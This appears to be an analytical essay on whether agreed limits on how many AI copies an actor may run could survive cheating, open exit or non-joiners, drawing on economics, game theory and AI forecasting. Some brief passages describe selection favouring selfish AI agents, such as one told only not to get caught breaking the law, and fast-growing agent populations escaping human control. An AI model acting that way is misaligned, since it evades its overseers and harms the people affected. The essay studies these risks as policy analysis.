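# Whether limits on copying AI can survive firms and states that break them

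## What a cap on AI copies is and why defection threatens it

A cap on AI copies is a limit, set by agreement or law, on how many copies of artificial intelligence (AI) systems a company, government or other actor may run. A copy, or instance, is one running process of an AI model that can work alongside others of the same model. People who favour such limits want to prevent power from shifting to the AI systems that multiply fastest, or to their owners.

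As of December 2026, nobody had tried a cap on the number of AI copies, so evidence on how one would fare comes from formal models, proposals for other kinds of AI limits, and arms control. This evidence carries over imperfectly. The main difficulty is that a cap restrains only the actors that keep to it (the compliers). An actor that exceeds the cap is a defector, whether it does so secretly, openly or because it never joined, and it may gain most when everyone else is holding back.

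### Why a copy costs so little

A trained model consists mostly of a huge set of numbers, called weights, stored in computer files. Developers find those numbers through training, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. They can then start another copy by loading the same files onto another set of chips, without repeating the training. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while the chips that run advanced AI are scarce, expensive and very hard to manufacture. The price of one more copy is therefore roughly the price of the chips and electricity it uses. Engineers call running a trained model "inference", and the computing power it uses "inference compute".

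A company that wants a second human engineer as good as its best one has to find that person, outbid other employers and wait while the newcomer learns the job. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a paper about hypothetical computer emulations of human brains, describes how an employer could instead save an emulated worker's state at regular intervals, pick the moment of peak productivity, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short task comes up. Human output varies a lot with tiredness and distraction, so such a copy could be much more productive than the same worker in an average hour. Current AI models do not get tired in that sense, but an owner with one good model can also run as many copies as the hardware will hold.

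OpenAI has already worked at this scale. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that settles a question about fluid motion open for roughly 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the run used 10,000 agents and lasted 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours if all of them worked throughout. No university could recruit 10,000 mathematicians for half a week.

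The research group Epoch AI notes in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that the human population can't double in a year, while companies have been doubling their stock of AI chips about that fast. It estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's hardware could support roughly 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AI could then do. The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million, so the estimate is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

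### The selection argument for limits

Selection is the process by which types that multiply faster come to make up more of the population. It requires neither biology nor a plan. Suppose some owners of AI spend all their spare income on running more copies, which earn money to pay for still more, while other owners divert part of their income to safety work or leisure. The first group will end up with a growing share of the copies. Likewise, AI agents that are copied more readily, whether by people or by themselves, will become more common. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds that the conditions for selection already exist: families of models replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing resources, and no system has to intend to reproduce. Copying quickly does not make an AI harmful, however, and the paper's model includes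 conditions under which selection favours AI that helps people.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what such copying might mean for politics. Humans take about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. AIs could reproduce almost instantly, and so could "uploads", which are human minds scanned and run on a computer, because a copy is identical to its original and doesn't need to grow up. Bostrom thought a population of uploads might double in days or less.

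Bostrom is concerned about what he calls eudaemonic agents, which keep conscious experience and the activities people value for their own sake, such as love, play and conversation. If keeping these things is a competitive disadvantage, agents that put everything into multiplying will prevail, even if they start as a small minority. Bostrom doubts that anyone could stop such multipliers from appearing, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times if they could. The remaining option is to change the incentives, through taxes, subsidies and perhaps some bans, so that all-out multiplication is no longer an advantage.

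A single country could do this within its borders, but it would lose some productivity, and rivals that did not do the same would outgrow it. Selection would then act among countries instead of individuals. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level, could rein in the process. A singleton has no outside competitors, so restraint would not put it at a competitive disadvantage.

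Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a widely shared moral code with provisions for its own enforcement. A copying cap that all the leading powers kept and jointly enforced would arguably amount to a singleton for that one purpose. He also argues that powers that expect to lose a competition may drop their restraint before any rival has overtaken them, so the expectation of losing could be enough to break a cap.

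Bostrom did not claim that the bad scenario is the default, and he warned that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. His later paper *What is a singleton?* (2006) describes singletons as potentially good, bad or neutral. The word "only" is probably the weakest part of the argument. In a 2017 reply, the blog Bayesian Investor pointed to the control of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a case where global coordination worked well without a singleton of the stronger sort. That success seemed to depend on wide agreement about the goal and how to measure it, and on detection and enforcement being cheap relative to what a defector stood to gain. Whether a copying cap could meet those conditions is an empirical question, and the reply described small violations of agreements about software as "unpleasantly hard" to detect.

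Bostrom's multipliers crowd out what people value. A later version of the argument is about losing control of AI altogether. Lo and Zhao discuss the work of Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that competition favours selfish AI agents. An agent is selfish in this sense if it spreads at others' expense, whether or not it intends to, as a cuckoo does when it leaves its eggs in another bird's nest.

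Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between militaries may wear down safety measures until competitive success decides which AI designs survive, and that this kind of selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. For example, a business agent told not to get caught breaking the law has every option open to an agent told never to break it, plus some others. It will tend to do better, and other companies will adopt agents like it. This could happen fast, since AI generations might pass in minutes. A few conscientious developers could not prevent it by building well-behaved systems.

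These arguments are conceptual and do not rest on measurements of real AI populations. Neither author proposed a numerical cap on copies. Hendrycks's suggested remedies are careful design of agents' motivations, constraints on what they may do, and institutions that encourage cooperation. A cap is narrower because it limits only how far any one actor can multiply its systems, and does not change which systems do best within that limit.

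### Three ways to write a cap

The most direct cap limits how many copies any one actor may run. This targets what worries people, but copies differ, so an owner at the limit could get more work from the same number by switching to larger or faster ones. Counting "human equivalents" instead would not help much, because the result depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI put GPT-5's output at around 19 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) a day. Dividing that by the number of tokens a person might "think" in a working day gives 80 million workers. Dividing it by the tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of human software tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million. An older method, which compares the hardware with the computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000. Counting running processes at least avoids the dispute over which method to use.

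A cap can also be a budget for inference compute. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and its speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a study of how compute limits would affect AI research, distinguishes a cap on total operations, which could reset at regular intervals, from a cap on hardware capacity. Aguirre proposes a limit on speed, starting at 10^20 FLOP/s, and describes chips that would do a licensed amount of work and then stop until they received new permission.

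However, his speed limit applies to each AI system, not to each owner. By his rough conversion, 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models in autumn 2025, enough for four separate systems each running at the limit. To work as a cap on copies, the limit would have to cover the total of everything an owner runs.

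Finally, a cap can limit the chips themselves. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, which is a large practical advantage. The compute study gives the example of a hardware cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second, which would let an actor own five H100s or 16 of the older A100s. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s for a private person. The drawback is that a chip can train a new model or run an old one, so a limit on chips restricts both.

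Caps on compute and chips also limit the number of copies only indirectly. As models become more efficient, the same hardware can run more of them. The compute study found that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If that also holds for the efficiency of running models, a fixed cap would allow more copies every year, and the parties would have to keep renegotiating it.

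The closest existing proposals limit AI training, research or deployment rather than the number of copies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that restricts training and research but preserves the use of current AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would slow the pace of research. Companies would log all their computing work, and in one illustration the share going to research on new capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, with 51% serving customers. A company could follow that rule and still run more copies than before. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that both the development and the deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can audit. Constraining deployment is closer to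 capping copies, since deployment is where copies multiply, but it does not set a maximum number.

### Who breaks a cap, and what breaking it means

Three kinds of actor can undermine a cap on AI copies. A member can cheat secretly, claiming to keep the cap while running extra copies, perhaps on undeclared chips. The others keep restraining themselves because they do not know. A member can also leave openly, by announcing that it is quitting or by visibly ceasing to comply. It gives up the advantage of surprise, but it may judge that the others cannot respond in time or will not want to. The third kind is an actor that never joined and so has broken no promise. It can expand from the first day, and better inspection of the members would not stop it.

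It also matters whether the defector is a firm or a state. A government can license companies, inspect their data centres, fine them and shut them down, and national law binds a company whether or not it agrees. However, Aguirre observes that developers can generally get around a local ban on a technology by moving elsewhere. States have no such authority above them, so they can inspect, pressure or sanction one another only as far as their own power allows. Aguirre's plan therefore relies on governments to stop companies and on agreements between governments to restrain the governments themselves.

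Philippe Fauchet argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026), an opinion article about limits on AI capability, that voluntary limits among companies "reward whoever ignores them". He sees the same weakness in American rules, which he thinks would be symbolic at best if China and Europe did not share them. His claim is probably too sweeping as a general law, because it assumes that ignoring a limit always benefits whoever does it. The benefit depends on how much extra copies are worth and on how other actors respond to them.

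Game theorists would ask whether keeping the cap is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because when everyone does it, no single driver benefits from switching to the left. Even if every actor signs in good faith, universal compliance with a copying cap is an equilibrium only if each does at least as well by staying within the limit as by exceeding it while the rest comply.

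Not every violation threatens the whole arrangement. A company that quietly runs 5% more copies than allowed to serve more customers is cheating, but it is not attempting a breakout, which means exceeding the cap to gain an advantage before others can respond. Size and speed matter more in a breakout than in ordinary cheating because the defector hopes its rivals will react too late. A cap may also start with only partial adoption, meaning that some capable actors accept it and others do not. Those that comply then face competitors with no limit before anyone has cheated.

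## How much advantage extra copies give a defector

Suppose a cap allows each company 100,000 copies of its AI models, and one company secretly runs a million. How much more work the company gets done depends on the task. If the copies answer customers' emails, they can work separately, and the company answers ten times as many. If they are all trying to prove the same theorem, many of them will try the same ideas, and much of the extra effort will be wasted.

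A common model treats output as proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of copies and λ (lambda) measures how well the work divides among them. At λ = 1, ten times the copies produce ten times the output. At λ = 0.5 they produce about 3.2 times as much, and at λ = 0.2 only about 1.6 times. A hundred times the copies would produce 100, 10 and 2.5 times the output for the same three values of λ. The formula can also be used to estimate λ from output. If ten agents do twice as much as one, λ is about 0.3.

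λ is not a fixed property of AI, and it can fall as N grows. Amdahl's law, an older rule from computer science, even puts a ceiling on the gain. If workers can share 90% of a task and the rest has to happen in sequence, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can do it more than ten times as fast. If they can share only half, ten workers are 1.8 times as fast and the ceiling is two.

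*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of AI agents doing small programming jobs, such as writing a library of mathematical functions. Highly parallel jobs generally gained more from extra agents than mixed or serial ones, as the law predicts, although the results varied with the model. Most experiments of this kind use no more than about a hundred agents, and none involves a cap on copies, so applying their results to a defector with a million copies is a large extrapolation.

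### Research

Research matters most here because it can produce better AI models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave up to 100 agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, ranging from geophysics to formal mathematics. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. When the agents worked alone, extra ones soon stopped helping much. Twenty agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Agents that shared notes in one large team did better at first, but teams of 100 scored lower than teams of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried them.

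The best score from many independent attempts rises slowly as attempts are added. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how much they vary), the expected best of N attempts is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds only about 0.7σ. This grows more slowly than any fixed power of N, so λ falls towards zero as more copies work independently on one problem. Real scores often don't follow a bell curve, but the formula still correctly predicted on 9 of the 12 tasks whether teams would beat solo agents.

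Running ten separate teams of ten agents and keeping the best team's result usually worked best. This arrangement scored 27% higher on average than 100 solo agents. On one task that involved turning a difficult proof into a form a computer can check, the best solo agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. A complier that organises its copies well could therefore outdo a defector that has many more copies but organises them badly.

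Outside mathematics, researchers usually need experiments, and AI experiments run on chips. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents that run long series of experiments, recommends using no more experiment agents than the hardware can keep busy. A defector that fills its chips with extra copies has fewer left for the experiments those copies propose. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan accounts for this by looking at research computing power as a whole. Gan sets λ, the exponent on computing power, at 0.5, so four times the computing power doubles the pace of progress and ten times gives about 3.2 times the pace. Gan assumed this value rather than measuring it.

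Judgement may be scarcer still. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* page reports that leading models can reliably do well-defined tasks from the group's own research but fail at the more open-ended parts. In a podcast discussion summarised by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, similarly distinguished research with a clear, measurable goal from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal beforehand. OpenAI's 10,000 agents had a fixed question about fluid motion, and others could check the proof. If a model chooses poor questions, its copies probably will too, however many there are.

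### Software

Three of the tasks that Wang and colleagues used measured how fast a piece of code ran on an AI chip, which makes them easy to compare. On average, a team of ten agents produced code that ran 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast as a single agent's. By the formula above, λ is about 0.27. However, there is a limit to how fast any one piece of code can run, and a software company has thousands of pieces to work on. If the company assigns different pieces to different copies, λ should be much higher.

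*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to work in organisations of up to nine agents, in which a "CEO" agent hires specialists. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the organisation scored 39.0% and a single agent 23.8%. The gains were largest on knowledge work that agents could divide, and there were none on the coding benchmarks.

A single agent that wrote as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the overall gain, but it took around three times as long to reach a similar score. A threefold speed-up from at most nine agents implies a λ of at least 0.5 for speed. The speed could matter more than the extra quality to a defector trying to finish before anyone notices. The defector would probably have to train its models for teamwork first, though, since the same set-up lowered scores on 12 of 16 benchmarks for each of two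 other models.

Adding programmers to a project also adds meetings and misunderstandings. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found the same pattern with AI agents. Extra agents first raised efficiency per agent, but then communication and duplicated work brought diminishing returns. The people who supervise agents are a further limit. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical model of human teams assisted by AI, agents that are ten times as capable cut the shortest possible time for a large project by only about 45%, because coordination takes up a larger share of the time as everything else speeds up.

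These limits apply within a project, but the industry as a whole has plenty of separate projects for agents to work on. According to GitHub figures quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the number of code changes that developers accepted on the platform tripled in less than a year, to 220 million a month. GitHub attributes the rise to AI agents. The number of changes is a poor measure of their value, but it suggests that software can absorb many more copies when they work on different projects.

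### Cyber operations

Hacking is easy to split up by target. In a controlled test reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, attacked six versions of the Firefox browser. It built working exploits for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. At that price, an attacker with ten times the copies could work on roughly ten times as many programs at once.

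Extra copies help less against a single target. On a browser-hacking task that Wang and colleagues scored from 0 to 16, one agent averaged 3.75 and a team of ten averaged 5.40. An attacker can also run out of valuable flaws to find, and an exploit loses its value once users install the fix. Defenders can run copies too, but a cap would limit how many the defenders who comply could use.

Polls in June and September 2026, summarised in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. But such polls would probably miss a state spying on a rival's laboratories or inspectors, the kind of operation that would matter most in a breakout.

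### Ordinary production

In customer service, bookkeeping or translation, copies hardly need to communicate, so λ should start close to 1. The limits come from outside the AI. A company with ten times as many AI planners still cannot move more goods than its lorries can hold, and extra AI agents on a help line are no use if the number of callers stays the same.

Nobody knows how much AI work the world will buy. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run enough of today's best agents around the clock to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If companies sold a fifth of that computing power at current prices, they would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If their revenue keeps growing fivefold a year,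 as it has recently, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows even faster, prices will fall and some agents will have nothing profitable to do.

Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, which is evidence against a glut, at least for now. A defector would do well in that market. Compliance with a cap would also make AI work scarcer and keep its price up, so a defector could sell its extra output for more.

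### How a modest edge can grow

A defector can reinvest its extra income in more copies, like the fast-multiplying owners in the selection argument. It can also use the copies for research to improve the model, which makes every copy more productive. A modest advantage can compound through either route.

The defector's lead may stop growing if its rival leaves the cap too. Suppose the defector has ten times as many copies as its rival when it is discovered and the rival leaves the cap. Both then put the same share of their output into new copies, and their models stay the same. At λ = 1, both grow at the same percentage rate, so the lead stays tenfold. At λ = 0.5, each of the defector's copies adds less than each of the rival's, so the rival grows at a faster percentage rate. By the time the rival has multiplied its copies a hundredfold, the lead has shrunk to about one and a half times.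 If the rival instead stays within the cap, the lead keeps growing at any λ above zero.

Better models can overturn this result. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, because research speeds up as the models improve. These figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate why a few months' head start might be worth little early on and a great deal later.

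Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips run agents much better than their arithmetic speed alone suggests, so each unit of computing power came to support nearly 1.8 times as many agents. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, an uncapped actor could expect to have ten times as many copies after about 18 months, even without any defection. A defector with ten times the permitted copies would therefore be roughly 18 months ahead of where that growth would have taken it from the limit.

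Some actors are growing faster than the world as a whole. Anthropic's spending on computing power is increasing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Companies evidently expect more agents to be worth having. But spending doesn't measure how much the agents produce, and a company at λ = 0.2 could double its use of agents every month and get only about 15% more from them each time.

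### A larger income and a decisive lead

Most of the gains described so far are in income or the speed of work. A decisive lead is an advantage that other actors cannot reverse even once they know about it. If a company earns an extra $10 billion by cheating, its government can still fine it and its competitors can still expand. By contrast, a state that could disable its rivals' data centres and weapons before they reacted would have a decisive lead.

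A large advantage in hardware has not been enough on its own to produce a long lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Yet Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the hacking ability that the best closed models had only six to seven months earlier. The comparison is loose because much of the American hardware serves ordinary customers, Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, and followers learn a lot from leaders. But all three would also help a defector's victims catch up.

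Theft would also help defectors. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also warns that China could steal such a system from an American laboratory. A stolen model would erase a lead in software, but the thief would still need chips to run it.

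Any estimate of how long a lead must be to become decisive is mostly guesswork. Under the assumptions of one variant of Gan's model, the leading country wins for good after 12 months of full-speed progress while its rival stands still. Nobody has an empirical basis for choosing 12 months over 6 or 30.

### Whether numbers decide

The argument that having more copies is decisive rests mainly on AI research. If enough copies can do everything that human researchers do, the defector gets a better model, which does research faster and widens the defector's lead. Some people expect this to happen without new hardware, in what they call a software-only singularity, where AI systems find ways to use a fixed stock of chips so much more efficiently that years of progress take months.

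In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, see signs that such a loop is starting. They build on estimates by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR put Anthropic's current rate of AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If λ for research labour were 0.5, for instance, the same speed-up would require nearly three times the workforce.

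All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will follow before 2028. They say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. Such a large surprise is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to expect further revisions. METR's estimate does not separate the effect of having more copies from the effect of having better ones, so we cannot use it to estimate what ten times as many copies of the same model would achieve.

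Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the main disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is about the software-only singularity. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect a feedback loop that runs through many orders of magnitude while computing power is fixed and the supply of real-world data is roughly fixed. Erdil puts the chance of such a loop in the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI systems do all the research.

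The disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil matters for how dangerous a defector would be, though neither was discussing caps on copies. If Kokotajlo is right, a company could hide extra research copies in the data centres it already has and have a far better model months later. If Erdil is right, those copies would soon run short of experiments and data, and the company would have to keep acquiring chips, which takes time and is harder to hide. The experiments with agent teams fit Erdil's view better, because extra agents soon bring diminishing returns. But the experiments all keep the model fixed, so they don't test what happens when the agents' work goes into improving the model.

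Even Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance of runaway progress within three years, which is high for something that might be irreversible. Patel notes that both guests think the world needs a plan in either case. A government deciding whether to trust a cap would have to prepare for the possibility that Kokotajlo is right.

### When extra copies would be decisive

Extra copies are most likely to be decisive when they can improve their own successors. The defector would need copies good enough to choose research questions as well as answer them, and enough spare chips to run experiments. Each improvement would have to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Rivals would have to stay within the cap long enough for the defector's lead to become decisive, either because they did not know about the defection or because they could not agree on a response.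 The defector would also have to protect the new model from theft. Copies used for hacking or military planning could be decisive without improving their successors, but only if they could prevent the other side from responding.

In most other circumstances, a defector would gain an advantage that others could still take away. Using ten times as many copies to sell ordinary services would bring in more money until customers or physical inputs ran short. On a single hard problem, a rival with a better model or better-organised teams could match the extra copies. Rivals with plenty of chips could also catch up by starting more copies as soon as they discovered the breach.

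## When keeping the cap is in each actor's interest

An actor that could gain by exceeding a cap on AI copies may still keep it, depending on how it expects its rivals to behave. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, the simplest version of this problem can be described with four numbers. Suppose two states have agreed to a cap, and each decides separately whether to keep it. T is what a state gets if it alone exceeds the cap, S is what it gets if it alone keeps the cap, C is what each gets if both keep it, and R is what each gets in an open race, where both exceed it.

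| | B keeps the cap | B exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the cap** | A gets C, B gets C | A gets S, B gets T |
| **A exceeds the cap** | A gets T, B gets S | A gets R, B gets R |

Each number combines everything the state cares about, including income, security and the risk of disaster. The exact values are usually guesswork. In *Against racing to AGI*, a paper on the race to build AI with general human-level abilities, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers in their tables beyond their order. The order is enough to tell which game the two states are playing.

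### Three games

Gan shows how to build the four payoffs from beliefs about AI. Gan models a pause in research on more capable AI, not a cap on copies, and the values are illustrative. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The two countries split control equally if both pause or both advance, and a country that advances alone gets all of it. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe would wipe out the value of both survival and control, and its probability is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

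If "advancing" means exceeding a copying cap, the same formula can produce three well-known games. Gan's figures give the prisoner's dilemma, and changing one probability gives either of the others.

| Game | Risk of catastrophe if one exceeds the cap | Risk if both do | T | C | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Stag hunt | 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
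| Chicken | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by exceeding the cap whatever B does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if B complies, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both exceed the cap and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by complying. A copying cap works like this only if extra copies bring a large advantage over a restrained rival and one actor's expansion adds only moderately to the danger. A company that wants more copies to answer customers' emails probably believes both conditions hold.

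The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each is tempted to chase a hare alone. C is higher than T, so neither state wants to exceed the cap if the other is keeping it. But R is higher than S, so neither wants to be the only one holding back. This model fits if one actor's surplus copies endanger everybody about as much as a full race would, for example because a single fast-growing population of AI agents could escape human control. Each state's best choice then depends on how likely it thinks the other is to comply. With the payoffs in the table, A should comply if it thinks B is at least two thirds likely to do so.

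In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but a crash is worst for both. The cap creates a similar game if the worst outcome for both states is a race, in which both exceed it. A state that is sure its rival will exceed the cap then does better to stay within it. This requires believing that two rival populations of copies expanding at once are much more dangerous than one, perhaps because each side would drop its safety measures to keep up. But it also gives each state a reason to expand first, so that the other has to accept it. With these payoffs, A gains by complying only if B is more than 78% likely to break the cap.

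### Which game is it?

The main dispute over these games concerns a race to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the usual case for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma, but reject its assumptions. They think supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' premises that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that, on those premises, a race makes great-power war and loss of control more likely and threatens liberal democracy, so states face a "trust dilemma" resembling the stag hunt.

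*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more gloomily, that fear of coming second can make players race however large the catastrophe. One possible explanation is that a shared catastrophe would also hit a state that held back. If its rival will probably cause the catastrophe anyway, the state gets little protection from holding back and gives up the chance of winning.

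*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The paper measures the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a small advantage greatly raises the chance of winning. The paper's formulas then make mutual racing the only equilibrium if the harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If success depends more on luck, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

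Unequal states can make different choices. Suppose one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. When the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader has enough of an advantage to be careful, while the laggard has little hope of winning unless it races. If this also applies to copying AI, the party that starts with less may be the most likely to break a cap.

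Public statements are weak evidence about which game AI companies are playing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were asked in January 2026 about a pause that every competitor would join. Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate one, and Dario Amodei said "I would prefer that." But C is higher than R in all three games, so we would expect these answers in any of them. It would be more revealing to ask whether they would still hold back if they could restart secretly and win.

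Nobody has measured how the danger from AI grows with the number of copies, so it is too early to say confidently which game a cap would be. The two sides might also be playing different games. Suppose A fears losing control and has the stag-hunt payoffs, while B thinks the fear is exaggerated and has the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. B exceeds the cap whatever A does. A expects this and races as well, since R is higher than S, so A's fear alone is not enough to preserve the cap.

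### When the choice comes round again

A real cap would last for years, so a state that cheats this year has to deal with its rival next year. This can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, each state could adopt a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, keeping the cap until either state violates it and then racing permanently.

Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the cap for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and then R in every later round, which adds up to T + δR/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

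C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The numerator is the cheat's immediate gain, and the denominator is how far its payoff drops once the race begins. With T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1, the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. If exceeding the cap were only slightly tempting, with T = 2.6, the threshold would be about 0.06.

δ covers both patience and the chance that there will be another round. A government that values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, and sees a 50% chance that the contest will still be open by then, has a δ of 0.45. That comfortably passes 0.32. However, the result depends on several assumptions, and AI strains some of them badly.

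The most important assumption is that the other state sees the cheating by the end of the round. If it takes k rounds to notice, the cheating state collects T in each of those rounds before the race starts, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R). With one-month rounds, δ must be at least 0.75 if detection takes four months and at least 0.91 if it takes a year.

The threat of future racing also depends on there being a next round. If a breakout has probability q of winning for good, and the winner then gets T in every round, keeping the cap is worthwhile only if δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R). If q is 50%, the threshold for δ doubles to 0.64. If q is above 68%, no amount of patience is enough. The dispute over whether hidden research copies could set off runaway progress is partly a dispute about q. Someone who expects a software-only singularity should rely much less on the threat of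 future racing than someone who expects shortages of chips and data to slow a defector down.

The formula also assumes that payoffs stay the same from round to round, although T may rise as AI improves. It assumes, too, that accusations are accurate. Under a grim trigger, one false accusation ends the cap for good. If inspectors wrongly reported a violation in 5% of rounds, the cap would last 20 rounds on average even if both members were honest. A more forgiving rule would help the cap survive mistakes, but it would also weaken the penalty for cheating.

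In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a similar threat between two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. Disaster becomes possible when the firms' capabilities get ahead of progress in safety. If the firms see each other's progress immediately and racing is a credible threat, they can sustain mutual restraint whenever it is worth at least as much to each of them as mutual racing. The condition doesn't depend on T because the rival responds before a defector can profit.

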